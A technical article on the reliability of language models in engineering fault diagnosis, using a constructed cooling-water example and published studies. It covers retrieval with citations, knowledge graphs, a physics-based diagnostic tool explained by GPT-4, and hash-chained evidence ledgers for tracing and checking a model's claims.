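# Reliability of language models in engineering diagnosis: tracing, validating and acting on their conclusions

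## What a language model does in fault diagnosis and why its answer is hard to check

Fault diagnosis means inferring what has gone wrong in a machine or process from how it behaves. Engineers have automated parts of the task for decades with physical models, statistics and trained classifiers. Large language models (LLMs), the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a recent addition. In *FaultExplainer*, Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) connected two OpenAI models to data from a simulated chemical plant, and they knew of no earlier language-model agent for the job. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2026) now lists "LLM based FDI" (fault detection and isolation) as a keyword for its 2027 fault-diagnosis conference.

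Engineers use language models for quite different jobs, some close to a plant's controls and some far from them. In any of these jobs, the model can answer in fluent prose that reads the same whether it is based on measurements, textbook knowledge or nothing. How much this matters depends on how the plant already handles faults.

### From a sensor reading to an action

A fault is an abnormal condition of equipment, a sensor, an actuator or a process that can degrade operation. Most faults are not directly visible, so the control room has to rely on symptoms in its readings. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a symptom as a change of an observable quantity from normal behaviour. It also distinguishes detection (whether a fault is present, and since when) from isolation (its kind and location) and identification (its size and how it develops). Diagnosis follows detection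 and includes isolation and identification.

Inferring a fault from its symptoms is difficult because one fault disturbs many readings, and automatic controllers then disturb them further. Khan and colleagues worked with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used to test fault diagnosis. When one supply line lost pressure, the feed flow fell by 8.9% while the controller pushed the corresponding feed load up by 13.1% to restore it. Someone looking only at the feed load would have thought the plant was getting more material. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that a system can detect the abnormal condition and still mistake a symptom for the root cause. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of recovery from faults in chemical plants, starts from the observation that even a correct diagnosis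 does not by itself determine the right intervention.

Meanwhile, the plant's control and protection systems respond without waiting for a diagnosis. The basic process control system, made up of the ordinary controllers, holds flows, levels and temperatures at their targets. Under the definition in EEMUA's *basic pcs*, a glossary entry from an association of engineering equipment users, it performs no safety function with a claimed safety integrity level of 1 or higher. These levels are the standard grades of reliability for protective functions. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* calls a disturbance that these controllers cannot handle an "abnormal situation". When one occurs, alarms alert the operator. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry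 it out. If the plant still crosses a safe limit, the safety instrumented system, which is independent protective logic, brings it to a safe state.

According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume a 1 in 10 chance that the operator of a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action when it is needed. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to 1 in 100 at best. The guidance also calls for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, because one faulty sensor feeding both could defeat both.

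When a site relies on an alarm to reduce the risk of a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response as part of the safety function, along with the sensor, the annunciator and the valve or switch the operator uses. A language model whose advice shapes that response is therefore also part of the safety function, even if it isn't connected to any of this equipment.

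### The cooling-water example

The following case is constructed. No plant supplied it, and the numbers are round ones chosen for easy arithmetic.

A fixed-speed centrifugal pump sends cooling water through a heat exchanger. Operators set the flow by hand with a valve, so no automatic controller reacts to the flow reading. Normally the flow transmitter reads 120 cubic metres per hour and the water warms from 26 to 34 °C. Over six hours the reading falls to 96, although nobody has touched the valve and the heat load has not changed. The motor current and the temperature downstream of the exchanger stay the same.

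Someone pastes the trends into a language model. Its answer is that falling flow at constant speed indicates a loss of pump performance, probably impeller wear, and that the crew should switch to the standby pump and inspect.

This paragraph is sensible but probably wrong. If 20% less water were carrying away the same heat, the water would warm by 10 °C instead of 8 °C and leave at 36 °C. A typical centrifugal pump also draws less current when it moves less water. Neither change has happened, and a drifting flow transmitter explains all three trends. The right action in that case is to check the transmitter against a portable meter, recalibrate it, and distrust its reading in the meantime, including in any low-flow trip that depends on it. Switching pumps would take a healthy pump out of service and leave the reading wrong.

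Diagnosing real systems often requires telling sensor drift from a true fault, but researchers have barely tested language models on this task. In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) built sensor drift into their simulator of a building's cooling system at Hitachi. They called telling the two apart "particularly challenging" and left it for future work.

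### Five jobs for a language model

The most direct use of a language model in fault diagnosis is to name the fault. Lee and colleagues gave OpenAI models a sliding window of hourly data from nine sensors, described the usual signs of three faults, and asked which of the three were present. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) also tested models on links between faults and sensor readings, but without live data. They used an IBM set of 2,667 multiple-choice questions about pumps, turbines, transformers and other machines. Some questions ask which sensor would reveal a given failure, and others ask which failure would explain a given sensor reading.

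Some systems use a language model only to explain a result that another tool has already reached. Chen, Li and colleagues used a conventional neural network to classify the wear of a cutting tool (*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, 2026). The language model had no access to the vibration signals. It received only a structured record: the wear state, the network's confidence, a second classifier's result, a review flag, an action code, and data on the five most influential features. At Argonne National Laboratory, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim used GPT-4 to explain a sensor fault that their physics-based tool, PRO-AID, had identified (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, 2024).

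Other systems have the model combine sources. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), the model can request more signal analyses before it decides on a fault, while a separate host program controls which measurements run and how their results may count toward the diagnosis. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) surveys designs that retrieve facts from fault databases and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) to support root-cause analysis and maintenance recommendations.

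A model that advises an operator goes further, taking over part of what the operator must do during a fault. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes this work as interpreting noisy and incomplete evidence, mapping it to the plant's layout and operating mode, and carrying out a safe recovery. People tend to accept automated advice and discount the evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias.

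The language model's job closest to the equipment is proposing commands. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for this in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. The model suggests a recovery action, such as a new setpoint, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. Conventional controllers keep the low-level loops, and the model never has authority to execute anything. They limit the model's role because language models may "hallucinate component names, propose infeasible actions, or ignore actuator limits".

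The jobs differ in what an engineer can hold the answer against, as the cooling-water case illustrates.

| Job | Possible output in the cooling-water case | What an engineer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the fault | "Pump degradation" | The fault that an inspection eventually finds |
| Explaining another tool's result | A paragraph on why a statistical monitor singled out the flow reading | The monitor's own output |
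| Combining sources | A verdict from the trends, the pump manual and the transmitter's calibration record | Each source separately |
| Advising an operator | "Switch to the standby pump and inspect" | Plant procedures and the diagnosis behind the advice |
| Proposing commands | Start pump B, then stop pump A | Interlocks, operating limits and a simulation |

A model's explanation of another tool's output can be checked most directly, because that output already exists and can be compared with the explanation. Advice and commands depend on the diagnosis, so any error in it carries over to them. For example, a model may give the correct sequence for a repair, such as starting pump B before stopping pump A, when the plant does not need that repair.

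### How the model arrives at its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Damarla and Zhu describe the machinery of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A first layer turns the input text into vectors, 28 successive blocks transform them, and a final layer turns the result into scores for possible next tokens. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

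P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is a setting called the sampling temperature (it has nothing to do with heat). Suppose the answer about the cooling water has reached "the most likely cause is a failing", and at τ = 1 the model assigns 0.6 to "pump", 0.3 to "transmitter" and 0.1 to "valve". Over many runs, about three answers in ten would name the transmitter. Lowering τ to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, "valve" drops out. Software that always takes the likeliest token would print "pump" every time, which makes the answer more repeatable and no more correct.

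The 0.6 is the probability of a word given the text before it. Only measurement can show whether it is close to the probability that the pump has failed. The chosen word also affects the text that follows. After "pump", the model is likely to write about impeller wear, just as it would have been likely to write about ageing electronics after "transmitter". Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before giving a verdict, but they generate that passage token by token in the same way.

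### Three meanings of "black box"

People who call a language model a black box may be making any of three complaints, and resolving one of them at a plant does not necessarily resolve the others.

One complaint is that nobody can read a language model's computation. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-7B and print its 7 billion parameters, but the printout would not show why the model answered "pump". Conventional neural networks have the same defect, including the wear classifier in Chen and colleagues' system. But that classifier always outputs one of three wear states, so engineers can score it against a set of labelled examples.

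The answer is also hard to check because the vendor withholds the model's weights (its parameters) and training data. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, all proprietary OpenAI models. The description of the Tennessee Eastman process, including its list of faults, has been public since 1993, but outsiders cannot find out whether these models were trained on it.

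Last, a provider can change a model that it hosts. Vyas and colleagues caution that cloud models "may still change without notice" even though they carry version numbers. An engineer's tests from March may therefore not apply to the model in use in June.

If a plant runs downloaded weights on its own server, the model version stays the same unless the plant changes it, and engineers can inspect the weights. However, the model's computation is no easier to interpret, and the developer may still withhold the training data.

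### A conclusion that an engineer can retrace

Statistical process monitoring is a useful contrast because engineers can inspect the calculation behind each alarm. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which starts from a record of normal operation. For each variable j, xⱼ is the current reading minus the normal mean, divided by the normal standard deviation. PCA finds a few directions, the principal components, along which the readings normally vary together. Component i has a loading pⱼᵢ for each variable and a variance λᵢ in the normal data. New readings get a score on each component, tᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼᵢxⱼ. The scores then give an estimate of each variable, x̂ⱼ = Σᵢ pⱼᵢtᵢ, which is its expected value if the normal pattern held.

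Two statistics summarise the result:

T² = Σᵢ tᵢ²/λᵢ

Q = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

T² grows when the readings move unusually far along the normal pattern. Q, also called the squared prediction error, grows when they break the pattern. Either one raises an alarm when it passes a limit computed from the normal data. Khan and colleagues used T² with a limit set for 1% false alarms and required six values in a row above it. They calculated the chance of a false alarm as one in a trillion. That assumes successive readings are independent, which they seldom are in a real process, so the true rate would be higher.

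Each statistic splits into a contribution from every variable:

contribution of variable j to T² = xⱼ Σᵢ pⱼᵢtᵢ/λᵢ

contribution of variable j to Q = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

As an example, we use the cooling-water case with its three variables and one retained component. We assume that in normal operation every pair of variables has a correlation of magnitude 0.9, with temperature moving opposite to flow and current, and that the fall from 120 to 96 is four standard deviations.

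| Readings | T² (1% limit 6.6) | Q (1% limit 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow reading falls, current and temperature steady | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| All three move together, as when someone throttles the valve | 17.1 | 0 |

In the first row, only Q raises an alarm. The readings no longer follow their usual relationship, and the flow reading accounts for 7.1 of the 10.7. Anyone with the same readings and loadings will get the same figures.

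The method is still sometimes wrong. In this example, a third of Q lands on current and temperature, which are healthy. Alcala and Qin proved in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008) that this smearing can put the largest contribution on a healthy variable even when a single sensor has failed badly. They then simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults among six variables. When Q detected the fault, its largest contribution was on the faulty sensor 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a rescaled version they proposed. But an engineer who suspects that a contribution is misleading can look up the loadings that produced it. Splitting the statistics is still current practice. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026), for example, splits both and flags each component whose contribution exceeds its own threshold.

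A contribution identifies only a variable, so someone still has to infer the fault, such as a drifting transmitter from a flow reading. In *FaultExplainer*, the language model did this using a description of the process and the six variables with the largest T² contributions. In one test, the true fault was random variation in the temperature of a feed stream, but the o1-preview model attributed the readings to slowly deteriorating reaction kinetics. In its explanation, the controllers had raised the feed of reactant A (up 43.9%) to maintain production, and the leftover material had then required more steam in the stripper, a separation column. This explanation was wrong, even though it accounted for all six deviations and agreed with the arithmetic, which was open to inspection. Khan and colleagues attributed the error partly to the PCA step, which had not selected any variable directly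 tied to the cause.

### Why the generated answer is harder to verify

A low-flow trip takes in one signal and outputs one of two states, whereas a language model can accept and return any text. Lee and colleagues tried only one wording of the prompt in each setting because the possible wordings are endless. Khan and colleagues ran some tests without giving the models a list of candidate faults, and got answers such as "Control System Malfunction" and "Feed Composition Change". They counted an answer as a success if it was correct or related to the true cause, but two graders could disagree about what counts as related.

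An engineer can also fully specify when the trip must stop the equipment, such as when flow stays below a set rate for a set number of seconds, but nobody can list the correct diagnosis for every combination of readings, plant history and phrasing. HSE notes that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 already demands more of subsystems without well-defined behaviour, such as programmable systems. A language model's behaviour is far less well defined than that of a conventional programmable system.

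A model's answer can also vary between runs. Lee and colleagues left the vendor's temperature and top-p settings at their defaults, as an ordinary user would, so the same readings could produce a different answer on another day. One good answer is therefore only one sample of the answers the system could give. HSE repeats industry guidance that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant".

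A language model mixes general knowledge with plant evidence, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. The prompt in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) confines the model to the evidence and a fixed reference text labelled "not evidence about this run", but an instruction cannot keep out what the model learned in training. In one false alarm that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the model described an airflow reading of 1000 as well above the previous maximum, which it gave in the same sentence as 1000. It then suggested a sensor malfunction or an operational fault, though there was none. Anyone can refute the remark about the maximum from the data, but the suggested malfunction is harder to rule out because sensors often do malfunction. "Impeller wear" in the cooling-water answer is plausible in the same way, since it is a common cause of lost flow, but no reading from this pump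 supports it.

A plant may learn the true cause of a fault late or never. In a simulator, the researcher injects the fault and knows the answer in advance. To test whether their models improved with feedback, Lee and colleagues also simulated an expert who supplied the correct label after every cycle. Few plants have such an expert, and *Agentic4PDM* starts from the premise that labelled fault examples are scarce. Suppose the crew in the cooling-water case follows the advice and switches pumps, and an instrument technician on a routine round recalibrates the flow transmitter during the same shift. The reading returns to 120, and the maintenance log records a correctly diagnosed pump fault, even though the recalibration may have been what corrected the reading.

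## Recording where each statement in a diagnosis comes from

The maintenance log in that example would mislead the next engineer because it records only the crew's conclusion. If the crew had also recorded which readings led them to blame the pump, the next engineer could check whether those readings came before or after the recalibration. Provenance is a record of this kind, which gives the source, time and version for each statement, and every processing step between the source and the statement.

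A statement is grounded if the cited evidence supports it. An ungrounded statement can still be true, and it takes separate tests to find out whether a grounded one had anything to do with how the model reached its answer. But an engineer who knows where a statement came from can check it without having to trust the model.

### From one answer to single claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can be true or false separately.
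2. Attach to each claim its source identifier, time stamp, sensor status or document revision, and any processing between the source and the prompt.
3. Check that the source exists, was valid at the time of the diagnosis, and supports the claim.
4. Decide whether the claims that pass are sufficient for the conclusion.

The short cooling-water answer contains at least five claims: the flow is falling, the pump's speed is constant, these two facts together indicate lost pump performance, impeller wear is the probable reason, and the standby pump is fit to take over. The last claim is unstated, but the advice depends on it. Splitting the answer into claims also forces more exact wording. A flow transmitter can support the claim that the flow *reading* is falling, but the crew needs to find out whether the flow itself is falling.

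Plants could adapt the decision record specified in *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care. The record contains the triggering event, a time stamp, pointers to the patient's data, and the source and identifier of each piece of evidence. It also includes a hash of the context, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if even one character of the data changes. An auditor can therefore confirm exactly what the model received. A plant would need to add the status of each sensor.

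The processing steps between a sensor and a language model are easy to forget when recording where a statement comes from. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), software turned raw sensor values into sentences before GPT-4o received them. The prompt also contained the operating limits, such as 80 °C for the coolant loops. A statement from GPT-4o that a temperature is within limits therefore depends on the sensor, the conversion to text and the version of the prompt.

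Summaries need the same care. The system in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) computes summaries from meter data by fixed rules and never gives the model the raw series. An engineer can rerun those calculations, but a summary can leave out what matters. If the cooling-water reading falls steadily from 120 to 96 over six hours, its mean is 108. A model given only the mean would have a 10% shortfall to explain and no sign of a trend.

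Software can look up whether a source exists and whether it is recent enough. It should also check that a document is the current revision and applies to the equipment being diagnosed. Arithmetic is sometimes enough to check whether a source supports a claim (a fall from 120 to 96 is 20%). If the source is text, a person or a second model has to read the passage, though the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

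Deciding whether the evidence for a statement is sufficient requires a rule written beforehand. *Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (2026), a proposal for exchanging health records, gives an example. A model approves an order for metformin, a diabetes drug, but the clinic's policy requires a valid kidney-function result and there is none on file. The software therefore records an abstention and does not place the order. A plant could likewise require every diagnosis of lost pump performance to cite the flow, the motor current and the temperature downstream of the exchanger.

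### The cooling-water answer, claim by claim

Suppose the crew asks the model to answer again at 14:00, this time with a citation for every claim. The citations below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Claim | Recorded source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The flow reading fell from 120 to 96 m³/h between 08:00 and 14:00 | Flow transmitter, five-minute averages from the plant's data archive, today, sensor status "good" | Supported |
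| The standby pump is in good condition | Vibration reading from the standby pump, 37 days old; the site accepts such readings for 7 days | Stale |
| Impeller wear is the probable cause | Pump manual, revision 4: a list of six causes of low flow, one of which is impeller wear | Real passage that does not support the claim |
| Falling flow at constant speed means that the pump is losing performance | None | No source |

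The problem with the claim about impeller wear is the easiest to miss. The cited page is in the current revision of the manual and mentions both low flow and impeller wear. But it lists impeller wear as one of six possible causes and doesn't rank them, so it supports calling impeller wear "possible" but not "probable". A reader who only confirms that the page exists would accept the claim.

The whole diagnosis depends on the claim without a source. That claim came from general knowledge and is too strong, because a drifting transmitter produces the same falling reading.

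Only the statement about the flow reading passes, and it is not enough to justify switching pumps. The table also omits the motor current and the downstream temperature, the two trends that count against a pump fault. The model did not cite them, so a reviewer who checks only its citations will miss them. One remedy is to ask the model for contrary evidence. *OperAItor* prompts the diagnosing model to list the evidence for and against each candidate fault, along with checks an operator could make to tell the candidates apart.

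### What each method can guarantee

Engineers have four main ways to tie a model's claims to sources. They differ in which of the checks software can enforce.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with citations | The cited passage exists and was in the prompt, provided that software verifies the citation | That it was the right passage, or that the answer follows from it |
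| Knowledge graph built from plant documents | The same query returns the same facts, along links that anyone can inspect | That the graph matches the plant |
| Symbolic engine between a diagnostic tool and the model | The diagnosis and the facts given to the model come from the tool | That the model's own sentences follow from those facts |
| Evidence ledger | Each cited entry came from a permitted source and nobody has altered it unnoticed | That the entry is true |

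### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents or data and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Software first cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. It converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

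where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, for example, passages were at most 1,500 characters long and the ten best went in. The score measures similarity of content. It does not reflect whether a passage is current or whether it applies to this plant. Damarla and Zhu warn that retrieved text can also be irrelevant or conflicting and so confuse the model.

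In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated five ways in which retrieval fails. The task was to interpret licensing documents for a power uprate, which is permission to run a reactor at higher power, rather than to diagnose faults. They had Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, answer questions using text retrieved from 20 documents (6,662 pages) for the Joseph M. Farley nuclear plant. They chose the cases as illustrations and reworded some questions to bring out different failures, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

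In one case, the question was about the design pressure of the containment, the structure around the reactor. The model answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), but the correct figure is 54. The retriever had missed the plant's own safety analysis report and picked a generic document for that type of plant, where the 55 is in square brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant to replace. The answer matches its source exactly, so it would pass a check that the source supports it. Catching the error would have required checking that the source applied to this plant.

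When Mapes and colleagues entered the phrase "Peak design pressure containment" instead of a full question, the retriever found the right page and the model answered 54, but it cited a table that does not contain that number.

Another question was whether the containment spray system keeps the peak pressure below the design value. A page in the collection contains the answer, but the retriever returned irrelevant text. The model correctly answered yes, but it relied on what it had learned in training and so had no source to cite. On a similar question about the spray system, it correctly answered that the spray lowers the pressure but expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak" instead of main steam line break, a serious accident. The last question was what MSLB means. The retriever again returned irrelevant text, and the model replied that it did not know.

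For someone diagnosing a fault, that last failure would be the least harmful. Every prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure and not to invent information. Given irrelevant text, the model followed this instruction when asked about MSLB but not when asked about the spray system, so such an instruction does not replace checking the answers afterwards.

Three of the five answers were right on the point in question and failed only on the citation, the missing source or the invented abbreviation. A test that scored only the final answers would have missed these failures. Current models are much stronger than Phi-3-small and would probably expand MSLB correctly, but they still cannot cite the plant's own report if the retriever leaves it out of the prompt.

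### Knowledge graphs built from plant documents

A program can follow the nodes and links of a knowledge graph without generating any text. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) uses a simplified auxiliary feedwater system as its case study. This system supplies emergency cooling water to the steam generators of a nuclear plant. GPT-4 built the graph from a written description of the system. One call to the model summarised the description, another turned the summary into structured data, and a third wrote the database commands. After each of these calls, another call checked the result and sent it back if it failed.

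The graph has one goal at the top. Below it come functions, subfunctions, components and success conditions, which are observable signs that a component is doing its job. At each level, an AND gate means that everything below must work, and an OR gate means that any one item is enough. To trace the effect of a failure, a program first calculates the chance that a component meets a success condition:

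P(success | data) = Σᵢ P(success | state i) × P(state i | data)

where the states are conditions such as operational, degraded and failed. It then combines these values upwards. With an AND gate, it multiplies the probabilities. With an OR gate, it multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Both rules assume that the items fail independently.

An error in one gate can greatly change the result. In this system, an AND gate joins three water storage tanks. Suppose two tanks each have a 0.99 chance of success and the third has fallen to 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The tanks together then have a 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.49 chance of success. If the language model had written OR by mistake, the program would calculate 0.99995, which would not alarm anyone.

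Marandi and colleagues built the graph five times from the same description and checked every element by hand:

| Element | True number | Correct, on average | Hallucinated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Subfunctions | 9 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Components | 19 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| AND/OR gates | 33 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| Success conditions | 39 | 37.2 | 1.8 |

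In total, about 99.6 of the 105 elements were correct, so some errors remained even though a model call had checked every stage. Gates were the least accurate, with about two wrong in each graph. In every row, the correct and hallucinated elements add up exactly to the true number, so there is no separate count of missing elements. That matters because, as Marandi and colleagues acknowledge, omitting a single important node can break a chain of reasoning.

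In each of five runs, they then asked the language model 60 questions, such as what the failure of a tank would affect. On average, the model chose the right kind of operation and gave it valid inputs for 58 of them. This result is good but narrow, because they had fine-tuned the model on example questions paired with the right operations. The test also involved no actual faults, and it measured whether the model called the right program, not whether a diagnosis was correct.

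The same team's follow-up, *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models*, used a larger system, the low-pressure coolant injection system of the decommissioned Millstone Unit 1 reactor. GPT-4o built the graph one layer at a time from retrieved passages. In each of five runs, it found every goal, function and subfunction but missed one to three components and two to six success conditions. It got 89% to 96% of the gates right between subfunctions and components, where the logic is densest. The runs differed even though the sampling temperature was 0.

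The team graded each whole graph with an integrity score, which is the average accuracy of the elements multiplied by exp(−E/(N × S)). Here, E is the weighted total of structural errors, N is the number of nodes and links in the correct graph, and S is a constant that the researchers choose. The mean score was 90.4 out of 100 when the model expanded one parent element per prompt and 86.4 when it expanded 15. Raising S from 0.4 to 0.6 also lifted the mean for one set of five runs from 86.5 to 90.7. The score is therefore useful for comparing ways of building a graph, but a score of 90 isn't a suitable pass mark for a plant.

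A program then reasons over the finished graph by fixed rules, so any error in the graph carries into the diagnosis. The team warns of this and requires experts to validate the graph. Those experts need to see the text behind each node. Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) state in *LLM-Based Retrieval-Augmented Construction of Dynamic Master Logic Models for System Diagnostics* that each modelling step stays traceable to specific parts of the source documents. But the algorithm in the follow-up writes only an identifier and a name for each node. A plant that adopts the method should also store the passage and the document revision, so that an engineer who doubts an AND gate can look up the sentence it came from. The revision also shows which nodes need review after a piping change.

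### PRO-AID: a physics tool diagnoses and a language model explains

Another approach is to have a separate program make the diagnosis and use the language model only to explain it. Argonne did this in 2024, when it had GPT-4 explain the conclusions of PRO-AID. PRO-AID uses equations that must balance in a healthy plant, such as the heat balance across an exchanger. If the difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, is clearly not zero, at least one sensor or component in that equation is faulty.

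In the cooling-water case, the flow multiplied by the temperature rise must stay constant while the heat load is constant. The product is normally 120 × 8 = 960, but it is now 96 × 8 = 768, so the equation no longer balances. If the flow had really fallen to 96, the temperature rise would have increased to 10 °C and kept the product at 960, so a worn pump cannot explain this residual. The equation relating flow to motor current also fails. A drifting flow transmitter is the only single fault that would make both equations fail.

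In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim tested the system on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne. Operators added 10 °C to the output of thermocouple TC 117 at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became active, and from this pattern PRO-AID diagnosed a fault in TC 117. GPT-4 then named the fault and listed the five residuals and the sensors behind them.

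That list shows why an explanation has to be complete. A flow meter, FT 103, appears in the same five residuals as TC 117, so the active residuals alone do not distinguish the two. The diagnosis also depends on which residuals were inactive. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 answered that those faults would have triggered a different set of residuals. This agrees with PRO-AID's logic, but an operator who suspected the flow meter would still not know which inactive residual ruled it out.

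A program called the Symbolic Engine sat between PRO-AID and GPT-4. It held a graph linking residuals, faults, components and sensors, calculated statistics on recent readings, and selected what went into GPT-4's prompt. The researchers wanted to prevent hallucinations by constraining the model's output, but the mechanism they describe restricts its input, and GPT-4 still wrote its own sentences.

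In one of their examples, they asked GPT-4 about TC 119, a healthy sensor. It described a rising standard deviation, with readings "becoming less consistent over time", but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct and the statistics came from the engine, but the description does not support the conclusion. A stricter design would have software insert the tool's results into fixed sentences, but operators would then lose the ability to ask free-form questions, one of the reasons for adding a language model.

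Argonne National Laboratory has since made the language model a component of PRO-AID. It has also added a vision-language model that reads a plant's piping and instrumentation diagram and writes the tool's input file. PRO-AID now ranks candidate faults by probability and automatically drops failed sensors from its calculations. Argonne has used it in studies with nuclear operators on a full-scope simulator and on equipment data from two US utilities, but gives no error rates for the explanations or for the reading of diagrams. Errors in reading diagrams matter more, because a misread connection would become part of the physical model that produces the diagnosis. An engineer should therefore check the input file against the drawing before anyone relies on the tool.

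### The evidence ledger

An evidence ledger is a protected log of measurements and plant facts that a recommendation may cite. In *OperAItor*, which runs on a simulated chemical plant, the platform writes the ledger and the language model can only refer to it. The entries cover current measurements, monitoring statistics, alarms, interlocks, pump conditions and trends. When the model proposes an action, software runs a series of checks, including whether the cited evidence is in the ledger and is of the kind required for that action.

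The ledger is hash-chained, meaning that each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

where eₖ is entry k, hₖ is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes it. If someone later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the rest of the chain. The plant should therefore keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere that this person cannot reach.

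The model's own statements must not count as evidence in such a ledger. Otherwise, the model could output "pump A has lost performance" at 14:00, and the software would store this as an entry. At 14:05, another call to the model could recommend switching pumps and cite that entry. The recommendation would pass every check because the entry exists, is recent and supports it, but the only support would be the model's own earlier statement. *OperAItor* prevents this by treating the model's diagnostic statements as untrusted hypotheses, which cannot satisfy a requirement for evidence. It can still record them so that an investigator can later see what the model concluded.

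*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, states that "Evidence should be trusted because of its source and provenance", regardless of how trustworthy the model rates it. It recommends separating plant measurements, retrieved documents, information typed in by users, stale values and unsupported model statements.

The name "evidence ledger" can also refer to notes that a model writes for itself. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and test environment for models that forecast events, the model keeps an "evidence_ledger" because its reasoning does not carry over from one step to the next. This is reasonable for notes, but it would not protect a plant. Anyone buying a system with an evidence ledger should ask who or what can write to it.

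A model's statement can also enter the evidence indirectly. A year after the cooling-water case, a retrieval system may find the work order that lists the pump as the cause and present it as evidence that this pump wears quickly. The risk is practical, because the maintenance system in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* is already in production use and includes work-order history in the evidence it gives the model. A work order should therefore record whether its diagnosis came from an inspection or from a model.

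Several entries may also depend on one instrument. For example, a low-flow alarm, a downward trend and a high contribution to the Q statistic can all come from the same flow transmitter, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* instructs its models to note when several articles rely on one press release, which is a similar problem. In a plant, software can trace each entry to its sensor and count the sensors instead of the entries.

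### When the record is right and the reading is wrong

The cooling-water ledger could mislead the crew even if every entry were recorded correctly. It would prove that the transmitter reported 96 m³/h, but not that water was flowing at that rate. The entry could have the right transmitter, the right time, an unbroken chain of hashes and a sensor status of "good", and the reading could still be wrong. The status flag typically covers faults that the transmitter can detect in itself, such as failed electronics, but usually not slow drift. The health-records proposal states the same limit on its guarantee. Accepted claims are traceable to recorded evidence, but the evidence need not "perfectly mirror the world".

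A false reading can also make a dangerous state look normal. One fault in *OperAItor* makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The controller adjusts a vent to hold the reading at the normal 3.0 bar. If it succeeded, the real pressure would be 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the first high-pressure interlock acts. A ledger that copied the controller's reading would show 3.0 bar throughout. The false reading cannot disable the simulation's interlocks because they use the true pressure, which is not available in a real plant.

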